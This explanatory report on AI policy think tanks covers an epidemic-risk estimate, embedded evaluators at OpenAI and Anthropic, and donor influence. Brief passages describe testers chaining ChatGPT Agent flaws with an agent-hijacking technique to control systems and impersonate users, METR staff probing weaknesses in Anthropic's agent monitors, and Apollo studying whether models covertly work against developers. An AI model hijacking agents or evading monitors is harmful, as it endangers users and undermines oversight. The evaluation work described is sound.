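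At 0.15% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 670 years, and at 1.0% about once a century. Over ten years, the chance of at least one would rise from about 1.5% to nearly 10%.

Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year is an average over many years, and in most of them nobody would die. Dividing it by the rise of 0.85 percentage points implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. He put the yearly cost at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. The damage would be greater if AI or other tools also helped attackers discover new viruses, but good safeguards could greatly reduce it.

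Any estimate like this multiplies several uncertain numbers, such as how many people could make the pathogen, what fraction of them would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. If each of three numbers could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 27 times too high or too low.

The six specialists and five forecasters who reached similar medians were reviewing a report that already contained Righetti's estimate, and people who have just read a number tend to stay close to it. Estimates from eleven people who hadn't seen it would have been stronger support. Experts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In separate GovAI research on epidemic risk, models had already passed capability thresholds that experts hadn't expected them to reach until after 2030.

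Developers would find the model most useful for deciding how large a rise in capability should trigger new safeguards. GovAI plans to use its research on biological risk to inform such thresholds. But it wrote its annual report within weeks of publishing the model, too soon to know whether any developer would use the model. The incentive problem is especially clear here because the public would bear nearly all of the $100 billion.

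### Reporting flaws to developers

Outsiders find faults in AI products already on sale. In 2025, GovAI researchers contributed to the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed better ways for third parties to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Disclosure matters because a developer can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard about. Whoever finds the flaw also has to report it to the developer without alerting people who might exploit it.

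OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its users. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but its testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says the collaboration led to stronger safeguards.

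Outsiders' work changed a product in this case, but the change can't be credited to the 2025 paper, because OpenAI had already been working with CAISI for more than a year by that September. CAISI also had a formal agreement and early access to the product, while an independent researcher who happens to find a flaw may have neither. Representative Deborah Ross's 2026 bill for a voluntary reporting programme would help such researchers if Congress passes it.

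Outside researchers can find some flaws only if the company gives them access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with the non-profit Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses.

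### Evaluators inside the companies

METR is an evaluator rather than a think tank, and much of its work depends on companies' private evidence, whereas GovAI mostly works from public evidence. The two kinds of organisation overlap, since METR also writes about safety policy and two of its staff co-wrote STREAM. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

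In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators would watch models during training, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture.

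Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware and office space. METR has also set up an internal barrier to keep colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

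OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

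The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited information, for a review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
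| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to interview staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that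 no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this.

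Think tanks probably deserve little credit for these programmes. Part of what Anthropic now wants resembles the compliance reviews that GovAI researchers proposed in 2025, but Anthropic had already promised such reviews by then. The security failures of summer 2026 better explain the timing. At OpenAI, as thezvi notes, none of the four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which would be the part closest to GovAI's proposal.

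### Access and independence

METR has more access at Anthropic than SecureBio does, and more freedom to publish, so evaluators don't always have to give up one to get the other. Companies seem to reserve the best terms for evaluators they already trust, or whose approval they value most. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

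Evaluators still learn things they can't tell anyone else. METR can object publicly to a redaction but can't reveal what was redacted. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A worried engineer could therefore show Apollo where to look, but what the engineer said might never appear in its report. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would know where to be suspicious.

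The company also chooses its evaluators and decides how long they stay. Mother Jones reports that METR and its fellow investigators had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Accenture also has a possible conflict of interest because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other major business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

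Think tank researchers without inside access can publish without a company redacting their work, but they have less evidence. Righetti's estimate, for example, depends on a 10-point rise in capability that he had to assume. An evaluator with access to unreleased models and a company's unpublished tests could investigate that assumption directly, though a laboratory study with real graduates would be better.

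An evaluator can have long access to a company and still criticize it. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, saw evidence that the public didn't, and judged the company's redactions justified on balance. The following May, METR (2026) was much harsher about another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

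## Funding, independence and access

METR turns down money from the companies it assesses, so it depends on donors. Think tanks also depend on donors, because they mostly give their research away.

### Who pays

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60% of it on staff, including the fellows, and about 20% on offices and equipment. The rest paid for events, travel, lawyers and other contractors. GovAI names three grant-makers among its donors: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. It also received many donations through two online platforms. Its annual report doesn't give the amounts, so readers can't tell whether GovAI could survive the loss of any one donor.

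Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and has long funded work on threats that future AI might pose to human survival. It gave $97 million to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, between 2019 and 2021. That was almost all of CSET's funding, as Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation.

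IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations or from anyone else it believes might compromise its independence. According to its *Governance* page, which names no donors, all its funding comes from non-profit foundations and individuals. But a foundation can own part of an AI company. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to charity in 2025. The ban on for-profit money would not stop IAPS from taking a grant funded by those shares.

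GCRI relied on one named donor, Gordon Irlam, for its open calls. He paid for its nine AI projects in 2020, and GCRI credited his "continued support" for the 2023 round. One loyal donor can keep a tiny institute going when larger foundations aren't interested, but the institute may have to close a programme if that donor loses interest.

### Grants from AI companies

AI companies also fund research by people they don't employ. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropic donors to create the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 applicants. They shared over $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. One recipient, the California Institute of Technology, received money to use AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins.

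The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Frontier Model Forum took over, so an industry body now manages money for research on its own members' products. The Forum describes the selection of the 11 as rigorous but names no reviewers. In its announcement, the Forum doesn't say whether the companies can see or delay the results.

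Two of the recipients later agreed to evaluate AI companies, with Apollo Research evaluating OpenAI and SecureBio evaluating Anthropic. Their grants were for separate projects and came from a shared fund, which is safer than a direct payment because no single company can easily punish an evaluator by withdrawing its money. The funding still creates a conflict of interest, and readers of their evaluations should know about it.

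In August 2026, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the total at $1 million in cash, about $71,000 per project, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. More than 400 people and organisations applied. The projects last six months, and the results are due in 2027.

OpenAI said it wanted others to test and challenge the proposals in a policy paper it had published in April. Some of the projects could reach conclusions unwelcome to OpenAI. The Tax Foundation will study how to tax an economy changed by AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology will look for signs that an AI system is improving itself uncontrollably. Other projects fit OpenAI's interests better. Two examine a "Right to AI", and another compares how American states can expand their electricity supply for data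 centres.

OpenAI didn't name the people who chose the winners, whereas IFP names its advisers, one of whom is an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI also didn't say whether recipients need its approval to publish. Many recipients have promised a public report, so readers could notice if one never appeared, but they couldn't tell if OpenAI had asked for changes.

### Questions, people and text

A donor can influence research by choosing the questions, choosing the people or controlling the text.

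OpenAI chose the questions for its grants by requiring applicants to respond to themes it had set. Philanthropic donors do this too. In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy chose the broad subjects of all three grants but let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide which projects to spend the money on.

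Even if every study paid for in this way were accurate, the studies as a group could still mislead. Suppose one foundation pays for 20 careful studies of AI and bioweapons, and nobody pays for a study of biased hiring software. A legislator who reads all 20 will know much more about the first problem and may wrongly conclude that it is the only serious one. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who advises CDT's AI lab, criticized Open Philanthropy on similar grounds in 2023. She feared that its focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

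Donors who worry about catastrophes may also get research on other subjects. GovAI's researchers estimated in 2025 that language models could directly help with 17% of the tasks done by an average American company's workforce. They also ran a randomised trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested.

Open Philanthropy helped to create a fellowship, now run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that places technology experts in Congress, government agencies and think tanks. Spokespeople for both organisations told Politico that they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. However, according to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share a worldview.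 This suggests that the fellowship preferred people interested in the subject but did not test their opinions. Such people probably take catastrophic risks more seriously than most.

None of the investigations into these donors describes a donor changing a think tank's text. SecureBio can publish only the parts of its review of Anthropic's risk report that Anthropic approves, which is the closest documented case, but it involves access rather than a donation. Donors may also influence a text without changing it, since an author who worries about the next grant can soften a sentence before anyone else reads it, and an investigation is unlikely to find that.

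### The dispute over donor networks in Washington

Bordelon reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows. Three senators who led the Senate majority leader's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI.

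Critics objected that Open Philanthropy had close ties to companies the new laws would cover. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a much smaller organisation, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

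Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied that it or its grantees were trying to make money, and said it had no active role in choosing or placing fellows. Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions.

Much of the disagreement was about who would benefit from licences. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Both could be right, depending on the competitor. If only models that cost $1 billion to train needed a licence, a start-up with $10 million could ignore the rule, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI couldn't. Anthropic co-founder Jack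 Clark had opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition makes it harder to argue that the senators' fellows were simply promoting the company's agenda.

RAND attracted separate criticism. In April 2023 one of its scientists, Jeff Alstott, emailed a licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal wasn't final and that its rules prevented donors from influencing its analysis. Those rules may well have worked, but people outside the email chain couldn't check the proposal because they didn't know about it.

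Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the order required companies to report on their AI systems. RAND replied that its job is to research important subjects and share what it finds. Politico's report is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but weaker evidence that RAND's donors did.

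#### From Congress to the White House

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked four federal agencies about AI staff paid by outside organisations. His letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Bordelon's article. He later questioned RAND about its role in the executive order, then asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the law by trying to influence American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out GovAI, which had recently co-hosted a conference in San Francisco. The letter was a senator's accusation and did not establish that GovAI had broken the law.

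Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That supports its claim to be non-partisan, but fellows placed with both parties could still share a view of AI. Horizon's own profiles of two fellows mentioned their work on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support, as do many people whose main concern is China's military. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

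The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, while working at the White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic later defended. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it, so CSET's donor was not paying for his White House work. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties don't prove a donor dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

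The dispute grew much harsher in autumn 2026, after security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic and calls to slow AI development. The White House adviser David Sacks described groups linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that people sometimes misunderstood the movement's ideas and that it could explain them better. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reported that other critics saw the administration's attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

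The writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR had a reason to review Anthropic favorably because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund the foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. METR had announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he did not benefit from them personally.

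His reply answers the charge of personal greed, but a foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Forbes estimated that the donated stake could be as much as 0.8% of the company, worth nearly $8 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research that same month, which is some evidence against Bass's theory.

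#### Why Congress borrows its experts

Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s to make government smaller. Many congressional offices now depend on outside fellows and company briefings to understand AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta spent $26 million, more than twice GovAI's budget. A new version of the Office of Technology Assessment might cost about $100 million a year.

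The best argument for programmes like Horizon's is that if Congress banned privately funded fellows without hiring experts of its own, its members would probably rely more on company lobbyists. Zwetsloot made this argument himself when he said he hoped such programmes would one day be unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute sees the fellowships as broadly positive but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

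### A small field

In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors analysed AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with a shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked at its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that the community's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other.

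This account fits the way many people enter AI policy. A student might read 80,000 Hours, join the Effective Altruism Forum, win a fellowship and later answer an expert survey, hearing similar assumptions at each stage. Agreement within the field is therefore weaker evidence for its claims than it would be if its members had reached their views separately. This doesn't show that the claims are false, since climate scientists and economists also train their successors.

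The philosopher Theodore Lechterman, quoted in AFP's *Effective Altruism*, thinks the movement's reliance on data appeals more to engineers and entrepreneurs than to humanities graduates. A think tank that recruits mainly through the movement may therefore find many people who can estimate the probability of an epidemic, but few who have studied how earlier technologies affected workers.

People also move between think tanks, governments and AI developers. Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Frontier Model Forum. Jade Leung helped found and lead GovAI, worked for OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and an adviser to the British prime minister. Matheny went from CSET to the White House and then to RAND, and in 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed that post for conflicts and that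 he had no financial interest in the company.

People who move between AI companies and think tanks spread knowledge that is hard to get any other way. Someone who has worked at OpenAI, for example, knows which safety promises its engineers take seriously. But a think tank researcher who hopes to work there next year has a reason to hold back criticism of the company. In their research on how companies relax their safeguards, GovAI staff criticised clauses used by both Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The prospect of jobs at those companies has therefore not silenced them, but nobody can count the criticisms that researchers decided not to make.

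Some people hold positions at both a donor and a think tank it funds, too. Michael Aird runs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI, and is also a GovAI affiliate. GovAI lists both positions on its team page but doesn't say whether he stays out of Longview's decisions about grants to GovAI.

### Who gets left out

GCRI's 2023 call required only a short email, and respondents came from 15 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Vietnam. But about half were in the United States or Britain, probably because most people who heard about the call already belonged to English-speaking networks.

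Location matters more for fellowships in London or Washington. Even with a salary and a visa, someone caring for a parent in Nairobi may be unable to leave for three months. In 2025, GovAI also ran a part-time online policy course, which 16 people completed, compared with 81 who took the full-time fellowship. The course taught AI policy, but its students did not work in an office with people who might later hire them.

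Language can be a less visible barrier. GovAI looks for clear writing, which is reasonable for a research job, but a written application in English also favours people who have worked in English for longer. An official in Brasília might understand data centre regulation better than other applicants and still lose to one who writes English more fluently. GovAI's annual report doesn't break down applicants by country or first language, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

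Company grants also have geographical gaps. OpenAI's 14 projects are in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. None is in Africa, where ChatGPT users will be affected by policies that other countries develop.

Unpaid reviewing raises the same problem as GCRI's unpaid volunteering. A professor can review a think tank's draft during working hours, while a freelance researcher loses a day's income. Paying 20 reviewers $500 each would cost $10,000, less than 0.1% of what GovAI spent in 2025. GovAI has also piloted mentoring for women who want to enter the field, which may help with contacts and confidence but doesn't replace lost income.

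### Comparing the safeguards

Think tanks and their critics mostly discuss four ways to protect independence.

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | GovAI names its main donors | Readers don't learn the amounts or the conditions |
| Recusal | Stretton would keep congressional fellows off issues that matter to their funders | It could bar experts from the subject they know best |
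| Donor limits | IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations | Foundations may own shares in AI companies |
| Outside review | Eleven specialists and forecasters checked GovAI's epidemic estimate | Reviewers check the answer, not the choice of question |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to put in place. Donors can do some of it themselves, as Open Philanthropy did when it published the size of its grants to RAND. Think tanks should also publish the conditions attached to each grant. CSET says it has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and RAND says its rules stop donors from influencing its conclusions. Outsiders could check those statements much more easily if they could read the relevant grant terms.

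Recusal works well for narrow conflicts. Aird, for example, could easily leave the room when Longview discusses GovAI. But recusal works badly for Horizon, whose original funder cares about AI policy as a whole. Under Stretton's rule, a fellow hired for their knowledge of AI might have to spend the year on other issues.

None of the four does much to limit a donor's power to choose the research questions. To limit that power, a think tank needs donors who disagree about what matters, or money it can spend on any subject. CNAS, a Washington think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants, accepts money from a broad range of sources, so it can more easily withstand losing one. IAPS's ban on company money protects it from the influence of the businesses it studies but makes it more dependent on foundations.
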